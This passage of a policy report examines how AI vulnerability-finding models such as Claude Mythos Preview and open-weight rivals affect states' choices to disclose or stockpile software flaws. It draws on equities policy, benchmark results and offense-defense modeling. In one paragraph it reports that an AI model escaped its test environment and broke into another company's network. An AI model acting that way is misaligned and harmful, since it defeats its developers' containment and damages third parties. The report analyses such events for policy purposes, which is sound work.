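If the United States did disclose nearly everything it finds, China would see a steady supply of patches but often could not tell from the notices who had found the flaws. Governments can choose to take credit. In January 2020 the NSA let Microsoft credit it with finding a serious flaw in how Windows checked digital certificates, which computers use to confirm that software and websites are genuine. This showed publicly that the agency had given up a flaw that would have been useful for spying.

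But a public disclosure shows only that one flaw is gone. A state could disclose 39 flaws it had little use for and keep one that gave it access to every ministry in its rival's capital. Its disclosure rate would be 97.5 percent, but its rival would be in nearly as much danger as before. A rival also can't be sure that the next president will keep the policy.

The United States and China can each find reasons to worry in the other's published rules, and neither can check the practice that might reassure it. China's regulation requires companies to report flaws to the state within 48 hours. The American charter states a preference for disclosure but allows exemptions for partner agreements and sensitive operations.

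When a government discloses a flaw, its rival gets the patch too, so disclosure protects the rival even if it never notices. Disclosure rules therefore reduce mutual vulnerability much more than the fear it causes. But a government that doesn't know its rival has shown restraint has no reason to show restraint in return.

When a government withholds details about a flaw, even its own citizens can struggle to tell why. In early December 2026, American officials announced that AI companies had privately told them about weaknesses in some encryption now in use, but did not name the affected algorithms. Soghoian (2026) observed in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the most useful technical information had come from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. Secrecy may protect users until they can switch to safer encryption, but it would also give the NSA time to exploit the weaknesses, and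 people outside the government cannot tell whether it is doing so.

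## What AI can find, and which states can use it

AI systems can now find flaws in programs that human experts have searched for years, and can build working exploits for many of them. How this affects the dilemma depends on which states have the systems. If rivals are all equally good at finding flaws, each should expect the others to find many of the ones it keeps secret. If one state is much better at it than the rest, it may alarm them even if it uses its lead only to repair its own software, because they can't tell whether that is all it is doing.

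### A contest with planted flaws

Nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains, so researchers usually can't say what share of them a search has found. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, avoided this problem in its AI Cyber Challenge by planting flaws in open-source software. Competing teams built automated systems to find and repair them.

Seven teams reached the August 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, where their systems searched 54 million lines of code. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent). In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37 percent and patched 25 percent. Some accounts of the final give 77 and 61 percent, figures from DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, which counted 70 planted flaws before the organizers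 corrected the number to 63.

The 86 percent is the combined result of seven systems, so each one probably found a smaller share. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The maintainers of one program had independently found and patched one of these, a small example of rediscovery.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. The presentation shows that this was the cost of each successful submission, and that a team could make several submissions about one flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and AI models, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws they found, including the repairs. An agency would pay about the same for a week's work by an expert who costs $250,000 a year.

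DARPA announced that all seven teams would release their systems as open-source software. Any government can therefore build on what those systems could do in 2025.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calls the model "strikingly capable" at computer security. Anthropic said it had used the model over the previous few weeks to find thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser.

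According to Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026), the company's researchers gave the model a program in an isolated environment and asked it to find a vulnerability. The model tested possible flaws and wrote a report showing how to reproduce the one it found. Several copies worked on different parts of the program, and a final copy checked which of the reported flaws were real and important.

Companies have an interest in describing their products as powerful, so outside tests matter. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute found the model a step up in a field that was already improving fast. The biggest gains came in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out an attack from beginning to end. Mythos Preview completed one range in three out of ten attempts, and no other model had completed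 it before.

The fullest independent assessment is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It separates finding a flaw from building an exploit, and the evidence for a jump in ability is much better for building exploits.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index of how well AI models build exploits. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI says that people who had seen little difference between the two models had either compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier version of Mythos Preview or used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

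The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organizations published 142 percent more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 average, and 262 percent more in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so they were searching much more than before. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if given the same funding. AISLE, a security startup, reported that even some small models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognizing a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

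The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already run several AI scanners on their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it worked better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI infers that AI was already very good at finding flaws before April. The result may also mean that repeated searches can find nearly all the flaws that current tools can detect, at least in a program as carefully maintained as curl.

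Other users were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as equal to elite security researchers, although it found no new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that the latest models did a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Palo Alto Networks and the internet company Cloudflare both found that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into one serious exploit. This makes equities decisions harder, because a board that judges flaws one at a time could keep secret a flaw that seems harmless alone but completes such a combination.

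The most important finding for a state that hunts for flaws may be that the model raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. An agency could always buy more searching, but until recently it needed scarce experts to check the results. A model that proves a flaw is real by building an exploit does much of that checking.

Newer models have since outperformed Mythos Preview. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, and it succeeded in 36.7 percent of runs on a test of complete attacks, compared with 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview. In September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first.

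### A company's equities decision

In April, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected companies through a program called Project Glasswing, rather than releasing it to the public. The aim was to let the companies repair their software before attackers had anything similar. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, calls this a "differential access program", meaning that defenders get a capability before others do.

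Anthropic, a private company, was in effect making equities decisions. It knew of thousands of unrepaired zero-days, while Healey had estimated in 2016 that the US government held only dozens. It had to decide whom to tell, in what order and how quickly. It chose to disclose the flaws to the software's makers, and had people check the serious ones before reporting them. These checks take time, but they spare makers thousands of doubtful reports.

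When Anthropic announced the model, makers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. A low figure is unsurprising so soon after the search, and makers may have patched more later. Still, it shows that the delay had moved from finding flaws to fixing them. The model could find flaws in weeks, but people still had to confirm them, write patches and persuade hospitals to install them.

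Unlike the NSA, Anthropic does not spy on foreign governments, so it loses no intelligence when it discloses a flaw, and its decisions are easier than those of the American equities board. But its list of unrepaired flaws carries the same risk of theft as the NSA's archive of exploits, and a thief would have had months to exploit them before most of the patches existed.

Glasswing also helped some countries more than others. Its patches make rivals less vulnerable where they use the same software, but the program did much less for the separate software that China is adopting. Chinese software makers could not use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own additions to Linux, and Chinese officials could not tell whether an American agency was using the model to search that code.

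### Washington's hold on the models

The US government soon began to influence who could use such models, and when. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on July 1. OpenAI also initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that these steps amount to licensing in practice.

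Early access has a good defensive purpose, because the government can find out what a model can do and warn hospitals and power companies before anyone else has it. But a month is also long enough to hunt for vulnerabilities with a model that no rival can use yet. The developers in RAND's study took a median of 22 days to build an exploit without such a model. The framework is not public, so foreign governments can't check whether it separates the agencies that test a model from those that attack foreign networks.

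The White House's Gold Eagle clearinghouse has the same problem. Software makers need help coordinating repairs because several companies may now find the same flaw in one week and report it separately. But the program also gathers many unpatched flaws in one place under government supervision. A Chinese official could ask who in Washington reads the reports to Gold Eagle before the patches come out, just as American researchers have asked where reports under China's 48-hour rule end up.

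### How far open-weight models trail

Controls like these matter only while the controlled models are well ahead of the alternatives. The main ones are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. A developer that learns a spy agency is using its closed model can cancel the account, but it can't take back an open-weight model that the agency has downloaded. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

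In October 2026, Epoch AI compared the two kinds of model on the index where Mythos Preview had scored well. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report the scores in *The Epoch Brief*.

| Model | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 157 |
| GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai | Open-weight | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Closed | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Closed | 165 |
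| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 171 |

The best open-weight model was therefore about where the best closed models had been in spring. Barry estimates the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Some of the scores come from few tests, so the true gap could be somewhat longer or shorter.

Government testers have reached similar results with different methods. In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, trailed the leading models by four months on narrow tasks and seven months on longer attacks in cyber ranges. In earlier evaluations, the gap was six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but still significantly weaker than the best American closed models.

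The gap has stayed roughly the same since then, while the models on both sides have improved. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, reports that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI matched Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published its model's weights about five months later, in November. Neither model completed the hardest range.

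The gap is smaller in general ability than in hacking. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed models on December 3. So a government that judged the American lead by general test scores might underestimate the lead in hacking.

Even a model that is six months behind can do a lot of damage. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox, whose developers add repairs to its public code before users receive the finished update. The model turned those repairs into working exploits for six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A typical exploit in RAND's data took roughly $15,000 of labor, although those developers started from a secret flaw rather than a published repair.

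Lee's result suggests that repairing Courier also puts its users at risk. If comparing the old program with the repaired one costs only $1,000, and the repair is visible before anyone can install it, every user is in danger for a few days, and the hospital that waits months to install it is in much more danger than before. A government that discloses a flaw still protects its own people in the end, but only if they install the patch quickly.

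### Why the measured gap may mislead

The published comparisons cover only models that companies have released. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both tested unreleased models that could do things their public ones were not known to do. A state that can use such models through a cooperative company has a longer lead than the public scores suggest. Those scores could also understate China's capabilities if its companies are keeping stronger models private.

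Computing power also matters, because the evidence from Glasswing suggests that a large budget may improve a search as much as a better model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. An American agency could therefore search more programs more often. But a state could still be dangerous after a much smaller search. At $1,000 each, a thousand exploits like those for Firefox would cost $1 million, which any major intelligence service can pay.

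The gap also depends on a country being limited to its own companies' models and those that anyone can download. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used its Claude models to run an "autonomous vulnerability research program". *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that the group found several zero-days in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. If students could use an American company's model to hunt for zero-days until the company noticed, a state agency could probably do so more discreetly.

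The United States therefore has a short lead. Each new generation of models gives American defenders a head start of several months, and American intelligence agencies can use the same head start if they choose.

### What attackers have done with AI

There is less evidence that states use these systems in real intrusions than there is about what the systems can do. Much of the evidence of state use comes from AI companies, which can see how customers use their own models but not what an agency does with a downloaded one. The public record therefore probably misses the most careful attackers.

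Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists several milestones in the use of AI for hacking. In late 2025, Anthropic reported the first large espionage campaign carried out almost entirely by AI, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Booz Allen also relays reports that suspected Chinese state hackers had used autonomous systems against several government organizations in another Asian country by mid-August 2026. The company has a commercial reason to stress the threat, because it sells cyber services to the US government and urges the government to build "cyber overmatch".

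One incident on the list involved no state. In July 2026, an AI model found new vulnerabilities, escaped from the environment where its developers were testing it, and broke into another company's working network. During a crisis, the victim of such an intrusion might well suspect a foreign government, as American officials suspected Iraq in 1998 of an intrusion carried out by teenagers. Buchanan's dilemma already depended on victims guessing at an intruder's purpose. In this case, no human intended the intrusion, but the victim could not have known that at first.

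Martin mentions leaked technical documents that appear to describe a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighboring countries' critical infrastructure, and perhaps for training AI to support them. If the documents are genuine, China may be applying AI to the same kind of target that Volt Typhoon chose, though rehearsal is weaker evidence of intent than access to a real power grid.

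For several months, known flaws increased much faster than attacks. Martin still reported this gap in mid-September, when the number of vulnerabilities had reached a record. A rush of critical disclosures in late October became known as "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialize. Lambert also thinks the strain on security teams may partly be a good sign, because it shows how many people are now working on repairs.

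### Fear without an attack

Chinese officials began to worry about American models before anyone had publicly accused the United States of using one to attack China. Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, reported in August that Beijing, which promotes open AI abroad, privately feared Mythos, a closed American model, because China could not get access to it.

The fear became public in September, when Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in a government journal as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He wrote that some countries and organizations could now find vulnerabilities quickly and in large numbers, and that this posed serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China.

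This is close to what Jervis's theory predicts. Anthropic had presented Mythos Preview as a tool for repairing the world's software, and much of the software it helped to repair also runs in China. But finding flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, so the head of a foreign intelligence service assessed what the model could do and gave little weight to its maker's stated purpose. American warnings are based on the same reasoning, with Booz Allen citing the abilities of Chinese models as a reason for the United States to move faster.

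Chen also had reasons to exaggerate. The first danger he listed was AI's threat to the Communist Party's political security, and he also complained about American export controls and closed models. A security minister who wants more authority and money will describe foreign capabilities in alarming terms, as Slayton observed of American officials. Chen's article is still good evidence that China has begun to treat a company's AI model as part of a rival state's arsenal.

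### Weaknesses in encryption

In late 2026, AI companies found weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption methods. Such a weakness is more valuable to a spy agency than most software flaws because it exposes every program that uses the method, even if the programmers made no mistakes. A vulnerability like Courier's is a mistake in one program that its maker can correct, but owners have to replace a weak encryption method, which can take years.

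In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how Mythos Preview had helped researchers find a weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and improve an attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected any system in use, so publishing them helped cryptographers without endangering anyone.

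On November 30, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the new "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said the attack was impractical. Two days later, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to move to post-quantum encryption immediately, because AI companies had privately reported discoveries about systems now in use. The two announcements concerned separate findings. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying they were "not in the same ballpark".

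In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had "promptly" told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected methods, explain how they had found the weaknesses, or say exactly when. They planned to finish replacing their own encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

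Researchers at two companies found weaknesses of this kind within months of each other, which suggests that a third company could too. The companies made much the same point when they noted that American laboratories are not the only ones. But they did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses, so the case can't be used to estimate a rediscovery rate.

The order of disclosure was reasonable. No single maker could fix the problem, and each additional person who learned the details might leak them. The US government could warn the operators of important systems and encourage others to switch to post-quantum encryption. The post-quantum standards are public, so Chinese and Russian programmers can adopt them too. About 70 percent of British internet traffic already has this protection, according to Whitehouse. The companies also gave a general warning by announcing that weaknesses exist,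 which they could have kept secret.

A rival government could interpret the same events very differently. The US government was the first institution to learn of the weaknesses, and its NSA breaks foreign encryption as well as protecting American secrets. Britain learned about them from its American partner through classified channels. Other governments had to rely on public statements that did not identify which of their systems were at risk. Because the companies withheld the dates, outsiders can't tell how long the NSA had the details before its warning on December 2.

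The delay could matter for years, because replacing an encryption method protects only messages sent afterwards. If one of the weaknesses makes recorded messages readable, a foreign ministry that changes its encryption tomorrow can't protect what it sent last year. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock once AI breakthroughs mature. Those adversaries will presumably assume that the NSA is collecting their data too.

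American and British officials tried to calm the public, but some of what they said would do little to reassure a rival government. Whitehouse expected exploitation of the weaknesses to remain "the domain of national security", beyond the reach of criminals. That is good news for people worried about bank fraud, but a foreign ministry worries mainly about other countries' national security agencies. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the White House promoted the companies' statement alongside one from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton called on AI companies to act in the interest of "the American people and the world", and also promised to ensure American leadership in these technologies.

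American companies gave the US government the kind of early knowledge that American critics object to in China's 48-hour rule, and no known law required them to. There is no public evidence that the NSA has exploited the weaknesses, and the companies may have had no safer choice. Chinese companies already had a strong reason to report to Beijing early, after what happened to Alibaba Cloud. If one of their laboratories finds a similar weakness, Beijing can now cite American practice to justify keeping the details secret.

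## Whether AI makes the dilemma worse

China's security minister has described American AI models as a danger to his country's infrastructure, but the same models might eventually leave China with fewer software flaws. Lohn listed 44 ways AI could affect cyber conflict and found the field too varied for a single answer about whether AI will help attackers or defenders. The cybersecurity dilemma raises the narrower question of whether AI strengthens or weakens the incentive for a state that wants only to be safe to hoard flaws and enter its rivals' networks.

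The argument that AI makes the dilemma worse has four premises:

1. Cheaper searching draws more states into hunting for flaws.
2. A state whose model is better for a while gains most by using it quietly.
3. Exploits stop working sooner, so their owners hurry to use them.
4. States can't see what models their rivals have, so they assume the worst.

The argument that AI weakens the dilemma also has four:

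1. Software makers and other defenders run the same kind of search as attackers.
2. Defenders find most of the flaws that attackers find.
3. The owners of the software install the patches.
4. Programmers don't add new flaws as fast as defenders remove old ones.

If the second set of premises is true, secret flaws run out and states have little left to stockpile. Both arguments could be right at different times, since the first mostly describes a period when defenders are still catching up and the second describes what happens if they succeed.

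### More states hunting

Hunting for flaws used to require skilled people whom few organizations could hire. Only a handful of spyware vendors could keep finding zero-days for Apple's iOS, according to a 2026 analysis by the Atlantic Council. One of them, NSO Group, reportedly held several exploits at once and switched between them as companies patched the flaws. AI tools now help with every stage of this work, so a vendor with moderate resources can produce much more. A government with few hackers of its own can buy from such a vendor.

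A government could also download a model. Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, expects people to share small open-source models without guardrails, the way they share ready-made hacking tools. He considers these models, especially when several work together, just as good as those from the leading companies. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail by six to seven months in hacking, which suggests that he exaggerates. But a model that far behind may still be good enough for a government that had no zero-days last year.

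There is good evidence that searching for vulnerabilities has become cheaper, but less evidence that more states have started doing it. Risky Bulletin's *White House lets private companies carry out offensive cyber ops* (2026) reports that hackers used publicly available AI tools to break into Taiwanese government networks and Thailand's finance ministry. The suspects were Chinese, so the case shows an experienced hacking power using these tools rather than a state that has just started hacking.

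More hunters would also make hoarding less attractive, since each state would be less likely to be a flaw's only holder.

### A short lead and quiet access

In the ChinaTalk discussion, Buchanan said that a state with something like Mythos would probably want to use it for intelligence or pre-positioning, finding vulnerabilities nobody else knew about and entering networks undetected. Michael Sulmeyer, a former assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, described success in cyberspace as a race between attackers who know about a problem and defenders who have to find it, fix it and distribute the fix. He said "it's pretty open season" if only the attackers know about the problem.

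The lead may be very short. Schneier (2026) pointed out in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* that the British AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general release, comparable to Mythos. But even a six-month lead could give a state access that lasts for years, because a patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. The state would therefore have reason to start breaking in at once.

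AI may also help intruders stay hidden. Sulmeyer considered five stages of an operation: studying the target, getting in, staying in, moving to other machines and producing the final effect. He thought AI might help least with the final effect and most with staying in, because an AI system can adapt to what is normal on a network, which people find hard to do remotely. If he is right, Slayton's objection that intruders struggle to keep their access for long is weaker, although defenders can also use AI to look for intruders.

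No public evidence shows that a government has used a leading model this way, but we can infer little from this because successful quiet use would leave few traces. Anthropic publicly announced its model and gave it to software makers, which is close to the opposite of what a state planning quiet use would want.

### Use it or lose it

In April 2026 alone, Mythos Preview found 90 critical flaws and 141 important ones in SharePoint, Microsoft's program for sharing documents, according to a ProPublica investigation that Techdirt republished. An agency keeping a SharePoint flaw secret had reason to worry that it was among them, because a patch would end the secrecy of any exploit that relied on it. Secret flaws probably don't last as long in programs that defenders are searching this thoroughly as they did in RAND's data.

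In Axelrod and Iliev's model, an owner whose exploits won't last should use them sooner and for lower stakes. A state could do this by attacking suddenly, but it could also use an exploit to plant a backdoor in a rival's network and keep its access after the exploit stops working.

Shorter exploit lifetimes could therefore lead states to break into foreign networks early and keep their access, instead of stockpiling exploits. This would make Buchanan's dilemma worse even if no state used its access to attack. A secret exploit doesn't alarm other states because they don't know about it, but a state may discover an intruder in its power grid and have to guess the intruder's purpose.

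Reports of intrusions in late 2026 fit this premise but don't confirm it. Wright (2026) reports in *Governments of Canada and the U.K Become the Latest Targets* that Canada had detected several weeks of suspicious activity in its networks by attackers using AI-enabled tools. In its statement, Canada blamed "malicious cyber threat actors", which could mean a state hurrying to use its exploits or criminals who had just acquired better tools.

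### Guessing at a rival's models

The fourth premise has better support, because China's security minister gave his warning without alleging any attack.

AI does make one part of a rival's ability easier to measure. Anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and test how many software flaws it finds, whereas nobody ever published test scores for the NSA's hackers. But these tests show only the least that China can do. Better testing of released models may correct some exaggerated fears, but a government worried about the most its rival might be able to do still can't rule out a stronger, unreleased model.

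### From sparse to dense search

Timothée Chauvin, who co-wrote Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview, thinks AI will eventually favor defenders. Chauvin's *Vulnerabilities and exploits* describes how people hunt for vulnerabilities as sparse sampling. There is far more code than people can examine, so attackers and defenders each look at small parts of it and seldom find the same flaws. Attackers lose a flaw from their arsenal when defenders find it too, so with little overlap they keep nearly all the flaws they find.

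Fuzzing, an earlier form of automation that feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it fails, did little to change this. It takes a lot of human work to set up, many important programs have had little of it, and it misses whole classes of flaw. AI can search much more widely with less preparation, which makes it possible to find a large share of a program's flaws. If defenders find every flaw in a program, attackers have no zero-days left in it.

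Chauvin estimates that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and methods, probably found 70 to 80 percent of the severe vulnerabilities in the code it reviewed. He therefore expects no later model to find as many old flaws. Nobody had looked for vulnerabilities in most of this code, and severe ones are often easy to spot once someone reads the right lines. He makes exceptions for some memory errors, mistakes that depend on the exact timing of events, and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols.

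His figure is, as he says, a best guess. Nobody knows how many flaws remain, and a more capable model might reveal kinds of flaw that nobody thought to count. The result for curl supports him, but few programs are as well maintained.

In August 2026, the cryptography professor Matthew Green made a bolder forecast in *Everything is about to “go dark”* (Green 2026). He expects major programs to run out of flaws that attackers can exploit remotely within about two years. Defenders are working through decades of old mistakes, and companies are building AI scanning into their release process for new code. Green doubts that anyone will find every flaw, but he thinks the number of useful ones is limited and that defenders will soon have found them.

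Bruce Schneier's forecasts lean the same way, with less confidence. In April, *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (Schneier, 2026) argued that AI tools for finding flaws are more useful to defenders than to attackers, because a defender who patches a flaw denies it to attackers forever. By June, *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* (Schneier, 2026) called it "unclear who will win". Schneier wrote that AI had already shown a superhuman ability to find flaws and write exploits, while a similar ability to write patches was only "probably coming".

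### A thousand flaws

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe had worked out the mathematics of sparse and dense search seven years earlier, in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). They asked how the offense-defense balance changes when both sides invest more, and compared the problem to building a wall along a border. A wall along half the border provides much less than half the protection of a complete one, because an attacker can go around it.

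In their model, the number of zero-days an attacker acquires equals the number of flaws it finds multiplied by the share defenders have missed. They assume that the two sides find flaws independently, that nobody adds new flaws, and that each side's finds grow in proportion to its effort until no flaws are left.

In an example made up for this report, a set of programs contains 1,000 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find a share *a* of them. The attacker is left with 1,000 × *a*(1 − *a*) flaws that the defender has not found.

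| Share each side finds | Flaws the attacker finds | Of these, flaws the defender also finds | Secret flaws left to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 95% | 950 | 902.5 | 47.5 |

Garfinkel and Dafoe predict that more searching by both sides helps the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and helps the defender after that. They expect this pattern to hold even if some of their assumptions are relaxed.

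The danger is greatest in the middle of the table. If both sides found 75 percent, the midpoint of Chauvin's estimate, the attacker would still have about 188 secret flaws, roughly four times as many as when both sides found 5 percent. Defenders could have searched most of the code and still face more secret flaws than before. Programs that no defender has searched with AI are at even greater risk.

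A lead for one side matters more than the total amount of searching. If the attacker finds 95 percent of the flaws and the defender finds 5 percent, the attacker has about 903 secret flaws. If those percentages are swapped, the attacker has 2.5. This is the case for giving defenders new models first, and why a rival would fear an intelligence agency that got them first.

Even 47.5 secret flaws could be enough for a state, since Stuxnet needed only four. The flaws would have to be in programs the state's targets use, so dense search would protect many targets, but a well-funded agency might still be able to break into the ones it cared about most.

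The "defender" in this model is everyone who wants flaws patched. An agency that finds a flaw and keeps it counts as an attacker, even if it works for a peaceful state. So if two governments doubled their hunting and stockpiled everything they found, they would not make the software any safer. The argument that AI weakens the dilemma depends on companies and volunteers who report what they find. They searched a great deal in 2026, and this is the argument's best-supported premise. Moore and colleagues' game does not include these companies and volunteers. If a company with a good AI model keeps finding and reporting the flaws that two states are hiding, it reduces the value of both stockpiles without either state having to trust the other.

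### Patches that nobody installs

Finding a flaw protects people only if they install the patch. In the case where each side finds 95 percent of the flaws, suppose that 30 percent of machines never receive patches. A patched machine is open to the 47.5 flaws that only the attacker knows, and an unpatched one is open to all 950 that the attacker knows. The average machine is therefore open to about 318 flaws (0.7 × 47.5 + 0.3 × 950).

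When each side finds half the flaws, the same calculation gives 325. Nearly doubling the share of flaws that defenders find barely helps the average machine, because the neglected machines become much worse off.

An attacker wouldn't have to search for flaws, because each of the defender's 950 patches shows where one used to be. AI can cheaply turn patches into exploits, as Lee's test on Firefox showed. Even a state that had never found a flaw of its own could then attack the unpatched machines in 950 ways. The 30 percent figure is an assumption, but many machines do go unpatched for years.

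Chauvin expects a rough transition in 2026 and 2027 for this reason. Owners rarely update internet-connected devices or the equipment that runs infrastructure, and some older machines can't accept updates. Researchers and companies published about 48,000 vulnerabilities in 2025, and many organizations have tens of thousands of unpatched cases.

Attackers have so far left most published flaws alone. In 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added around 240 flaws to its list of those attackers are known to exploit, while about 4,000 received a "critical" rating. Chauvin attributes this 17-fold gap mostly to attackers' lack of time, and expects it to disappear as AI writes exploits for them. He may overestimate the effect, because he assumes that every critical flaw is useful to an attacker, and earlier research suggested that malicious developers want only a small fraction of known flaws.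 But even if AI closed only part of the gap, attackers would exploit hundreds more flaws each year.

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call the organizations least able to respond "trailing-edge". These organizations depend on old software and have too few security staff. Murphy and Stone accept that some well-equipped companies may be able to use AI to prove mathematically that their software is correct, but they think the debate about offense and defense has overlooked how most companies operate. Ellis (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, describing an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because another program on it depends on something older than the iPhone. An attacker can use AI to try a published flaw on thousands of such machines without waiting for a committee's approval.

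Buchanan and Sulmeyer worried most about infrastructure. A browser like Chrome can force a restart to install a patch, but operators may have to keep critical systems running for months or years without interruption. Some of the companies that wrote their software no longer exist, or stopped supporting it long ago. Sulmeyer thought the whole process, from finding a flaw to installing the patch, would have to become much faster. ProPublica reported that in the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview was finding flaws faster than even Microsoft could patch them, and a manager told colleagues that engineers were in "a mad dash" to catch up.

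The case for optimism is weakest in assuming that owners install patches, and this assumption fails where the dilemma is most dangerous. Phones and browsers update themselves, so their secret flaws may become scarce and spying on them might get harder. But power grids and water systems, which states break into ahead of time to prepare for war, often don't update themselves and might remain easy to enter.

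### Whether rival models find the same flaws

In the stockpiling game, two equally skilled states both keep the flaws they find only if δ, the harm to their own publics, is no more than (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the chance of rediscovery. This limit is about 0.89 when *r* is 0.06, which is close to RAND's yearly figure. It falls to 0.33 when *r* is 0.5 and to about 0.05 when *r* is 0.9.

If AI raised the overlap between the flaws rivals find from 6 to 90 percent, mutual stockpiling would make sense only for flaws that posed little danger to the public. But a state that wrongly believed its AI model was unique would act as if the overlap were low.

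Chauvin thinks an attacker and a defender who used the same model on the same code would probably find many of the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe similarly suggested in 2019 that highly optimized tools might find the same flaws more often than people who search in their own ways. Such overlap would favor the defender. In the 1,000-flaw example, where each side finds half the flaws, the attacker keeps 250 if their discoveries are independent. If the defender finds 90 percent of what the attacker finds, the attacker keeps only 50.

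But rival states will often use different models. Chauvin thinks most severe vulnerabilities are superficial and any capable model that reads the right code should notice them. If so, different models should still find many of the same easy flaws. AISLE's results with small models offer some support for this, although those models were recognizing flaws that Anthropic had already found. Two models could recognize the same flaws when shown them and still find different ones when searching a large program.

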